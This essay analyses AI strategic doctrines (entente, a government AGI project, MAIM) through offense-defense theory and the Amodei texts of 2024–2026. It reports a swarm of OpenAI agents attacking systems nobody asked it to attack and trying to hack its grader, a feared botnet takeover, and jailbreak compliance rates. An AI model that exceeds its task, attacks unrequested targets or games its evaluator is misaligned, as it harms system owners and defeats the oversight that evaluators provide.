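# AI strategic doctrines as choices between centralized and pluralistic security

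## Security architectures and the offense-defense balance

Strategic doctrines for artificial intelligence are plans for getting a country, or the whole world, safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. Most are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, or superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all of it. The doctrines differ on who should build such systems and how much of that power anyone else should get.

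Four doctrines stand out. Under the entente strategy, a coalition of democracies gains and keeps a lead in AI, then brings other countries in on its own terms. Advocates of a government AGI project want a state, usually the United States, to build AGI itself or take charge of the companies building it. Open-source pluralists want to spread strong AI widely, largely through open-weight models (models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify), and focus on defenses that protect everybody. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance.

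Each of these plans, if it worked, would leave behind a security architecture, meaning a lasting arrangement of who holds dangerous capabilities, who can stop whom, and what happens to those who break the rules. Most proponents write about winning a race, guarding secrets, or keeping power out of the wrong hands rather than about architecture, and they usually focus on the next few years. Readers therefore have to infer the architecture from the proposals, and some proponents might dispute the result. The inference is still worth making because the winner of a race keeps its position over everyone else after the race ends.

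### Centralized and pluralistic orders

Security architectures range from centralized to pluralistic. In a centralized order, one actor, or a few acting together, holds the decisive capabilities and polices the rest. In a pluralistic order, many independent actors hold strong capabilities, and safety comes from defenses and from the checks they place on one another. Few real arrangements are entirely one or the other. Nuclear weapons fall somewhere in the middle, because nine states have them and none can police the others.

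An arrangement can also be pluralistic at one level and centralized at another. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes anarchy "at the top", where no government stands over the states, from anarchy "at the bottom", where even a well-run state cannot fully control what individuals do. This lack of full control is why murder persists in countries that try hard to prevent it. Suppose twenty states each had their own advanced AI, none could dictate to the others, and each decided which of its citizens could use a strong model and for what. This order would be pluralistic among states but almost entirely centralized for their citizens. Supporters of MAIM who also want to keep chips and weights away from terrorists are proposing something of this kind. Conversely, a single dominant coalition could let people inside its borders use nearly any model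 they like.

Tighter control within states might make the anarchy between them more dangerous. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on how well modern states could tax, conscript and persuade their own populations.

### Jervis and the security dilemma

Whether many independent powers can coexist safely depends heavily on the offense-defense balance, which is how much advantage attackers or defenders have when both sides make a comparable effort. The idea comes from the study of war between states, and its classic statement is political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

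The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Bars on the windows protect a household without threatening its neighbors, but military defenses often can't be separated from offense in this way. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid German trade and cut off German colonies, whatever the British intended. So two states that both want only to be left alone can arm against each other for years.

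Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and on the balance between offense and defense. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought that whether a weapon looked offensive or defensive depended on which end of it one was facing. Software that finds security flaws is a good modern example, since the same list of flaws is useful for breaking in and for patching. Jervis splits the offense-defense balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset a dollar of the other side's offense. The second is whether, with the forces it already has, the state is better off striking first or absorbing an attack. The first mostly governs arms races, while the second governs how dangerous a crisis is, because a state that expects to lose by waiting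 has a reason to attack first.

Jervis concludes that if defense has a large enough advantage and states are roughly equal in size, conquest becomes next to impossible and the lack of a world government stops mattering much. This argument, made decades before it was applied to AI, is the core of the case for a pluralistic order. Jervis also argues that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to join a larger and more secure unit, or else to arm heavily and attack at slight provocation. After the Napoleonic Wars, Austria's and Britain's vulnerability shaped what each wanted from the Congress system, the great powers' arrangement for managing European disputes. Austria, with strong powers on every side, wanted the system to be tight and to regulate most quarrels, while Britain, protected by the sea, preferred something less centralized.

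Nobody can reliably block a large nuclear attack, but if both sides can still retaliate after being hit, attacking makes no sense. Jervis treats this situation as equivalent to one where defense has the advantage, because security is fairly easy to achieve, both sides can have it at once, and neither gains by going first. This matters for MAIM because it means a plural order can rest on the power to punish an attack as well as the power to block one, provided the power to punish survives a first strike.

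### The dispute over measurement

Leaders act on their beliefs about the offense-defense balance, and they have often misjudged it. According to Jervis, the statesmen of 1914 had concluded from Bismarck's quick victories that offense wins, and they rushed to attack just as trenches and machine guns were giving defenders an overwhelming advantage.

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), Glaser and Kaufmann proposed defining the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They were responding to complaints that the field had no agreed definition of the balance and that nobody could measure it. These complaints persisted, and *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001) by Lynn-Jones, who had defended the theory, describes the dispute. Critics charged that Stephen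 Van Evera's definition, the broadest, included so many factors, such as diplomacy and domestic politics, that its main prediction, more war when conquest is easy, became circular. They also charged that Glaser and Kaufmann had confused the balance with power and skill. Several researchers tested whether the balance explains who wins battles or how often wars break out, and concluded that it does not. At a conference in 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter proposed abandoning the theory.

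Lynn-Jones draws a milder conclusion that seems right: analysts should work with several balances, each tied to a particular level and set of actors, rather than look for a single one. The claim that "AI favors offense" is nearly meaningless until someone specifies who is attacking whom and what would count as success.

The historical record should also make people more cautious about inferring policy from the offense-defense balance. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, a forum post, cites two trends. United States military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in step with the economy and its move online. War deaths per head of population show almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, even though weapons advanced from swords to hydrogen bombs. These trends put a burden of proof on anyone who expects the next technology to upset the balance.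 But death rates reflect how states adapted, so they could have stayed flat because institutions tightened as weapons grew more dangerous. A long average is also a weak guide to a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

The other argument is about which balance is desirable. In a model where two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack, *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that states do best when defense is far ahead and worst when offense has a moderate advantage. With a moderate offensive advantage, states pay for large arsenals to deter attack, and the wars that still occur are big. When offense is far ahead, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. A small improvement in defense could therefore leave states worse off if offense starts far ahead. The result applies to states that fight over something and then stop, so it offers little reassurance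 about people whose goal is mass death.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Most of this literature treats the offense-defense balance as fixed within an era. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how it changes as attacker and defender both invest more, which is close to what happens when AI makes skilled labor cheap for everyone. They use a contest success function, a formula for the attacker's expected success given the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's investment, D.

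Take a program with N hidden security flaws. Both sides search for them independently, a unit of effort turns up one flaw on average, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number of usable flaws is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each put in one unit of effort, the attacker ends up with 0.9 usable flaws. At five units each, the attacker has 2.5. At nine, the number falls back to 0.9, and at ten the defender has found every flaw, leaving the attacker none to use. Increasing effort equally on both sides first helps the attacker and then helps the defender, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive.

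A model of ground invasion produces the same shape. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because the enemy can walk around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. When forces are small, the attacker can mass troops at a gap. Once the defender has filled the whole line about as densely as troops can usefully stand, no gaps remain, and at equal density the defender wins. Both models produce this result because the attack surface is finite and the defender can fill it.

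They think it plausible that automated discovery of software flaws will favor offense in the short run and defense in the long run. The short-run effect is uncertain even on their own account, because defenders benefit from the start if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. The long-run prediction rests on assumptions that fit real software poorly. The simple model assumes that no new flaws appear, but programmers add them constantly, so defenders must find the great majority faster than new ones arrive. The model also covers only discovery, and attackers can still exploit a flaw that a company knows about but has not yet fixed on its customers' machines.

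In some contests, the advantage never shifts to the defender, however much both sides invest. If a ship's interceptors each stop an incoming missile nine times in ten and every missile that gets through hits, the ship takes one hit on average when ten missiles face ten interceptors, and a hundred when a thousand face a thousand. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to form a solid wall, since the interceptors would start destroying one another, so more spending on both sides favors the attacker here. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, which is an unfortunate gap because it is far from obvious what covering the whole attack surface would mean in biology.

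### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument from strong offense to central control is Bostrom's. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial), some are gray, and so far none has been black. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, physics students would have worked out the method sooner or later, and people would have started destroying cities.

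The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups before they act, no mechanism reliably solves the gravest disputes and coordination problems between states, and human motives vary widely. This variety would make easy mass destruction catastrophic, because deterrence would not stop everyone. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty, which is over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion.

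Bostrom argues that milder remedies would not be enough. Secrecy fails because others rediscover the secret. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, since for many possible weapons those who remained would be more than enough to cause a catastrophe. That leaves policing good enough to catch people while they are still preparing. His deliberately Orwellian example is a "freedom tag", a collar of cameras and microphones that everyone must wear, with AI monitoring the feeds. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Because a single lax state could allow the catastrophe, the world would also need a way to compel states to comply. Bostrom notes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose the scheme would suffice.

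Much of the argument's force is conditional. Bostrom considers the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A vulnerability can close again if someone finds a good defense. Some dangers also have a narrow choke point where they can be controlled. For example, a few closely monitored firms could sell synthetic DNA as a service, so that nobody needs a synthesis machine at home. This would centralize only one ingredient, and much of the disagreement between doctrines is about whether strong AI has a similar choke point.

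The main reply is that central control is itself a catastrophic risk. Bostrom grants much of this. A world government would be a single point of failure, and if a bad enough ideology or faction captured it, the regime might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way. He uses the term "turnkey totalitarianism" for a surveillance system built with the best intentions and left on standby, ready for use by whoever next controls it. He also includes the danger in his own catalogue of vulnerabilities, among the cases where powerful actors have an incentive to destroy. Rulers with an AI police force and robot workers might no longer need their populations, though he adds that they would also have less to gain from killing them.

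Bostrom's defense of building the standby system anyway is mostly about time. The system would take many years to set up, while a new weapon might give only hours or days of warning, and a careful project started in calm conditions might prevent a cruder one started in panic. These points are true, but the system brings its dangers from the first day, and the weapon it guards against may never appear. Deciding whether to build it means weighing the chance that one of very many people succeeds in an attack against the chance that one institution goes bad with nobody left outside to correct it. Nobody has good numbers for either, and Bostrom declines to say which way the overall balance falls.

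### Three balances

As Garfinkel and Dafoe insist, an offense-defense balance is always relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. Three such balances matter most for AI, and Bostrom's history of the atomic bomb shows how much they can differ for a single technology.

The misuse balance is the offense-defense balance between small malicious groups and the society they attack. With nuclear weapons, it favors defense because fissile material is so hard to produce. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had a nuclear weapon.

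The project-security balance is between an AI project and those who would steal from it or sabotage it. The Manhattan Project did badly at protecting itself from Soviet spies. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war, though without the spies it would probably have done so within another year or two. An AI model's weights are a file, so a thief can take a complete working copy, whereas a spy in the 1940s could take only the instructions for building a bomb.

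The interstate balance is between a state that leads in AI and its rivals. The United States briefly had a nuclear monopoly. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could retaliate after a first strike, largely because of submarines, so a lead in warheads no longer let either dictate to the other.

Different offense-defense balances can favor different security architectures for AI, as they did for nuclear weapons. If a few people with a strong model could cause a pandemic, that would be a reason to keep strong models in few hands. But if thieves could copy the weights of any project, limiting the number of projects would not keep those models in few hands. If rivals could easily wreck a leader's data centers, the leader would consider that a failure of project security, while supporters of MAIM would see the same vulnerability as what keeps the peace.

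Today's balance may also differ from the mature balance, which will hold once the relevant technologies are fully developed and which nobody yet knows. The ten-flaw example shows why extrapolating is risky. On the rising half of the curve, more effort on both sides appears to steadily favor the attacker, just as it does with missiles, and the record up to that point doesn't show whether the curve will turn. If it does turn, tight control makes sense only as a temporary measure that can later be undone. If destruction keeps its advantage even at maturity, then developing protective technology first, which Bostrom favors in any case, delays the problem without solving it.

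Four questions bring out the architecture in any of the doctrines:

1. Who holds the strongest AI? The answer may be a company, a government, a coalition, or anyone with enough computers.
2. Who can stop them? A court or a legislature might, and so might a rival state with a sabotage team. A plan that names nobody is relying on the holder's good character.
3. What happens to those outside? They may get access on conditions, or protection without access, or a threat. How they respond is part of whether the plan works, since a state that expects to lose everything by waiting has the motive to strike first that Jervis described.
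4. Which of the three balances must hold? Open-source pluralism needs a tolerable misuse balance. A government project needs to keep its secrets. The entente needs its lead over rivals to count for something, and MAIM needs AI projects to stay easy to sabotage.

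## The entente strategy of a leading democratic coalition

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed the entente strategy in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. This would give it a stick, military superiority, and a carrot, a share in AI's benefits for any country that backed its strategy for promoting democracy. Amodei likened the carrot to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the offer and no longer competing. The best outcome he could see was an "eternal 1991", a permanent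 version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival.

Three texts from 2026 developed this sketch into a program. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, mainly catalogued dangers, but it also added a deadline to the argument about chips. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei argued that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period for building powerful AI probably falls within those years, so selling China chips now would help it at the worst possible time. The essay also expressed more concern about democracies themselves. Its central demand, according to The Decoder, was that they use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quantified the lead the company wanted, and in June, Amodei's *Policy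 on the AI Exponential* described the coalition itself.

### How the coalition would work

The coalition would start by denying its rivals the means to build frontier AI. Under the June plan, members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and work together to keep both from adversaries. Amodei wants the United States to tighten its export controls on China and its allies to adopt similar ones, and he calls two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. The allies' help is essential because many of the companies that make the best chips and chipmaking equipment are Taiwanese, South Korean, Japanese or Dutch.

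In May Anthropic complained that the existing chip controls had gaps. Smugglers took chips into China, and Chinese companies trained models on banned chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which was possible because US law then covered chip sales but not remote use. Anthropic also wanted a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival model's outputs.

Anthropic argues that if governments close these gaps, the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, American labs release a much stronger model that China can't match until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to write the rules. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, the Chinese state puts AI to use faster than democracies do, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI from data centers across the developing world.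 Anthropic counts the second version as a defeat even though China is still behind. It estimated in May that American models were already at least several months ahead, so it regards something close to the present gap as too small.

The lead gives the coalition something to offer its members. They would get AI's economic benefits sooner, partly through shared rules. If they harmonized their medical approvals, for example, a drug designed with AI could reach patients in every member country faster. Members would also defend one another, and the June essay lists cyberdefenses, drones, classified computing and AI-driven intelligence among the things they should produce or share. Their regulators would hold AI developers to compatible safety standards, and their police and intelligence agencies would work together to catch terrorists trying to build biological weapons.

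Staying outside the coalition should become "less and less attractive." Amodei doesn't list the penalties, but the text implies that outsiders would go without the chips, the joint defense and much of the economic benefit. Membership would start with like-minded democracies and extend to less naturally aligned countries prepared to meet the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression and keeping safeguards against it. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. Amodei thinks that even if some regimes refuse, the coalition still puts democracies in the strongest position to contain and outcompete them.

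These terms suit some outsiders much better than others. A middle power that wants chips and has little attachment to mass surveillance could easily accept them. But a ruling party that relies on surveillance to stay in power might lose power by giving it up, and no drug-approval scheme would make up for that. The regime the plan is about is therefore the least likely to be persuaded by these incentives.

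### The case for a lead

The best argument for the entente is that powerful AI could make dictatorships much harder to overthrow. Dictators have always needed people to watch, arrest and shoot for them, and those people can refuse. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to control people on a scale that human officers alone could not achieve. Regimes often fall when soldiers or police change sides, and a regime that no longer needed either might never fall. If a repressive government led in AI, the result could be very hard to undo, which is a reason to make large sacrifices to prevent it.

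But a government doesn't need the world's best model to watch its own citizens, and a two-year-old model may be enough. If so, a lead of 12 to 24 months would delay automated repression inside China by about that long, unless the coalition used the time to change something else. The lead probably helps people outside China more, by limiting how much of the technology and influence Beijing can export.

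Whoever leads in AI also gets new attack capabilities first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack on its own. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

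Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a program with ten flaws. If the defender puts in nine units of search and the attacker one, the attacker ends up with 0.1 usable flaws on average. If they swap efforts, the attacker ends up with 8.1. The same tool can produce either result, and a head start lets one side search nearly alone. The head start protects people only if the leader uses it to patch flaws and the patches reach users before the other side catches up.

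The last argument is that a close race is bad for safety. With rivals just behind them, companies feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to hold them back. Anthropic says that only 3 of the top 13 Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American reference models. These figures are a reason to care who leads, but they are weak evidence that a wider gap would make the leader more careful. A long lead over China would also do nothing about the race among American companies, which became Amodei's main subject in the fall.

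### Spending the lead

In January, Amodei still thought it untenable to stop AI or slow it substantially. He wrote that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democratic world agreed to slow down. But he thought that if democracies could hold autocracies back for a few years by denying them chips, democracies would have time to build AI more carefully.

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Second, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no worse could take over the entire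 internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hinders this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

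Amodei also limits the second step. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), he wrote that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If the companies slow by more than that, projects associated with the CCP will pull ahead. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes the general form of this idea, in which companies that take alignment seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next competitor lasts, and "burn the lead" on research. The export controls, which Amodei still wants, would then serve a second purpose, because each month they delay China gives American labs another month they could spend on safety.

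In September, Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In November, he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Even if the American companies used their whole lead, leaving no margin, they would get only the low end of that extra time. To get the rest, they would need the longer lead that Anthropic wants by 2028, or an agreement with China.

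In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) keeps the doctrine's goal. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he wants to pursue coordination with China on safety without relaxing export controls. The new material is mostly domestic. He proposes legislation based on five principles, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, and needed time to better protect its model weights.

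In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that this has the order wrong. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international deal is likely necessary. He would pause AI research first, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, then negotiate hard, and resume only if the CCP seemed determined to race regardless. Both men think losing to China would be bad, but they disagree about how much a year of slowdown would improve safety. If Lifland is right, the entente can't deliver a safe outcome on its own, however well its export controls work.

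Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation while openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. That competition is a fair reason to check Anthropic's arguments carefully.

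Amodei's side can answer Xiang with Anthropic's argument from May that safety talks go best when the United States has a large lead. That may be right about bargaining power, but a weaker party also has to believe that the stronger one will ease off once it gets an agreement. These texts describe nothing Beijing could do, short of changing its form of government, to get the chip controls lifted.

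### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the closest existing thing to Amodei's coalition. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Its early partners included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India in February. The United States has reportedly sent partner states a letter telling them to choose sides.

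The resemblance is clearest in the supply chain. Pax Silica brings together many of the countries whose cooperation Amodei's export controls would need, and it treats chips and minerals as a shared strategic asset. If the reports are accurate, the letter is a blunt way to make staying outside less attractive.

Pax Silica lacks the standards that Amodei wants for his coalition. He would admit countries that are not natural allies only if they first gave up AI-powered repression. Qatar and the UAE, which are not democracies, brought capital, energy and room for data centers to Pax Silica. The agreement covers supply chains and investment, and it sets no conditions on how a government treats its own citizens. It also does not include the common safety testing that Amodei wants the coalition to adopt. Pax Silica is closer to the approach he criticized in June, which treats AI as an instrument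 of trade policy for spreading a country's own technology around the world, than to the coalition he proposes.

The coalition has the most bargaining power over a government before it joins, so it may struggle to add standards later, once the supply chain is secure. A government that already has its chips and data centers has little reason to accept new conditions on surveillance, and one that joined because Washington told it to choose may not feel bound by the coalition's values.

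### Tegmark's objection

Soon after Amodei's 2024 essay appeared, the physicist Max Tegmark objected that the entente coalition would be racing to build something nobody knows how to control. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if a superintelligence escapes its builder's control, both sides lose everything, whichever built it first. Tegmark concludes that each government has a selfish reason to stop its own companies from building such a system, with or without a treaty. Countries could still compete over what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable systems that help people with particular goals.

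If Tegmark is right about control, the entente has none of its promised benefits, because they all depend on the winner's AI doing what the winner wants. But his alternative gives a government a selfish reason to stop only if it believes it would lose control, so a government that trusts its engineers will keep racing.

Amodei has answered this kind of argument in two ways. In January he wrote that the pessimists mistake a vague conceptual argument about incentives for proof. He argued that they assume an AI will pursue a single goal relentlessly, whereas the models researchers study are much messier. In November he argued that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

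Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that all will go well if everyone does their job. The events of the summer also weakened the January reply. By Amodei's own account, the OpenAI agents acted like a fanatically devoted collective, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that graded them. This is close to the relentless pursuit of a single goal that he had thought unlikely. He responded by calling for a slowdown, which concedes part of Tegmark's point. Their remaining disagreement is over whether a year or so of careful work would be enough.

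### Bauschard's objection

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects to the further claim that a country that leads in AI will "militarily dominate" the others, as the September essay warned China could. He thinks Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it.

A country can lead in frontier models and trail in robotics, manufacturing, energy or the everyday use of AI. The September essay gives AI-driven drones as its example of domination. Fielding those drones requires finding minerals, making parts, training engineers and getting the finished aircraft to the battlefield, and a better model alone doesn't do these things. Bauschard would want to know whether a given advantage works reliably outside a benchmark, can beat the other side's countermeasures, and will outlast the next model release.

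He also finds a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warns that AI may slip out of human control, but when he writes about China, he treats the same systems as obedient instruments of the state that owns them. Amodei partly addresses this, since he expects Chinese projects to face alignment risks and considers domination only if they avoid them. But the same condition applies to American projects, and Amodei's claim that companies are carefully preventing the danger is generous after a summer in which agents attacked the wrong targets.

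The earlier texts answer Bauschard better than the September essay does. In June Amodei imagined a nation with 100 million AI geniuses that could put 10 million to work on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research, and so on. The idea is that AI at this level would speed up the factories and laboratories that Bauschard says a lead in models does not include. Anthropic had argued similarly in May that advanced models will shorten research cycles in chips, biotechnology and materials, and that a regime could field some new military capabilities within weeks.

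This supplies some of the missing steps. Ten million AI engineers can design a drone factory quickly, but the factory still has to be built, and neither text estimates how long the physical steps would take. Anthropic treats having the best models as the most important of four fronts in the competition, alongside domestic adoption, global distribution, and political stability during the economic transition. But it concedes that China could use near-frontier AI so much more effectively that the advantage would outweigh its weaker models. If that is possible, a lead of 12 to 24 months in models doesn't guarantee a lead in power.

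Finally, Bauschard worries that a large lead could cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Jervis makes the same point about states that expect to lose by waiting. Amodei's best reply is that the coalition is open to everyone, so outsiders can join instead of fighting. That helps only if they find the terms bearable, and Beijing probably would not.

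### Plural among members, centralized toward outsiders

Amodei presents the coalition as cooperation among sovereign states. The order he describes is fairly pluralistic among its members, who share the supply chain, defend one another and keep their own laws, but it is centralized toward everyone else. The members together decide who gets advanced chips and on what conditions, and they aim to be strong enough that no outsider can resist them. Calling this centralized is an inference from his proposals. Amodei might reply that a coalition anyone can join is not a monopoly, but the members still set the standards and judge who has met them.

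The coalition may be less equal than the description suggests. In Anthropic's favorable scenario, the few labs at the frontier are all in the United States. The June plan offers allies chips, defense and benefits, but not frontier models of their own or a vote on what American labs build. The allies do have leverage, because the United States cannot make the best chips without Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, but it would shrink if American industry, with AI's help, learned to do without them. Inside each country, Amodei would rely on mandatory testing, civil-liberties laws and checks on both companies and governments to restrain whoever holds the strongest systems.

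Amodei's view of misuse also supports limiting who has access to powerful AI. In a note to the June essay, he writes that truly severe biological risks may be harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Anthropic warns that once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards. A coalition that accepted both claims would have reason to restrict its own citizens' access to the strongest models, as well as its rivals'.

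The entente strategy depends most on the balance of power between states. Amodei writes that a nation facing a rival even three years ahead could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from World War II. The Marines' rifles, ships and aircraft came from centuries of industrial development, so the comparison holds only if AI can compress something like that into three years. It might, but the lead that Anthropic hopes for is at most two years, and the one that Amodei reported in November was usually a year or less. If such a gap gives only a modest advantage, the coalition has much less to offer newcomers and much less leverage over those who refuse to join, while its rivals would still have the grievance.

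The plan also needs the project-security balance to favor the defender, although a thief without enough chips would struggle to run a stolen model at scale or train its successor. Amodei would require developers to protect their weights, test their defenses regularly and work with the government against the most capable attackers. In November, Anthropic put off training its next model partly because its security was not yet good enough. The delay was responsible, but it also means that one of the companies whose lead the entente depends on did not think it could protect that lead well enough yet.

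## Proposals for a government AGI project

Under the entente, private companies build the strongest AI, and governments decide which countries get the chips. Advocates of a government AGI project think the companies are the weak point. They want the state to build AGI, pay for it, or take over the firms that are building it. The four main proposals differ on who would own the weights, who would be in command, and who could use the resulting AI, but people often call all of them a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the secret American program that produced the first atomic bombs.

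### A merged national project

The proposal closest to the original Manhattan Project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects the US government to react late and then move very fast, as it did with Covid. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He predicted that some version of this would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He presents it mainly as a forecast, because he can't imagine the government letting a startup build superintelligence.

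His model is the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, though he doesn't rule out putting the researchers on the government payroll. He doesn't settle who would legally own the weights. In practice the joint venture would hold them in facilities guarded by the state, and a government chain of command would decide how to use them. He suggests Senate confirmation for the key officials, since Congress didn't know about the original project. Even so, private companies would have an unusually large role for something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. American companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but none may possess a finished one.

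Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, the government would keep the military uses for itself. Companies could develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner. Close allies would join an inner group modeled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work. Other countries would get peaceful benefits if they agreed not to build superintelligence themselves. These international arrangements are close to Amodei's coalition, but Amodei would have regulators watch several competing companies at home, while Aschenbrenner would leave only one project.

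### Public money and public ownership

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, also borrowed the Manhattan Project's name. The first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The specific measures are much more ordinary. The government would help fund leading AI, cloud and data center companies and sign multiyear contracts with them. It would also give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that allows defense orders to be filled before others.

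The Commission doesn't mention who would own the weights or command the project, so presumably the companies would keep their models and customers. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies. The program would speed up the race without changing who holds power at the end. The first item on the Commission's 2025 list, a single agency to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions, fits the entente better.

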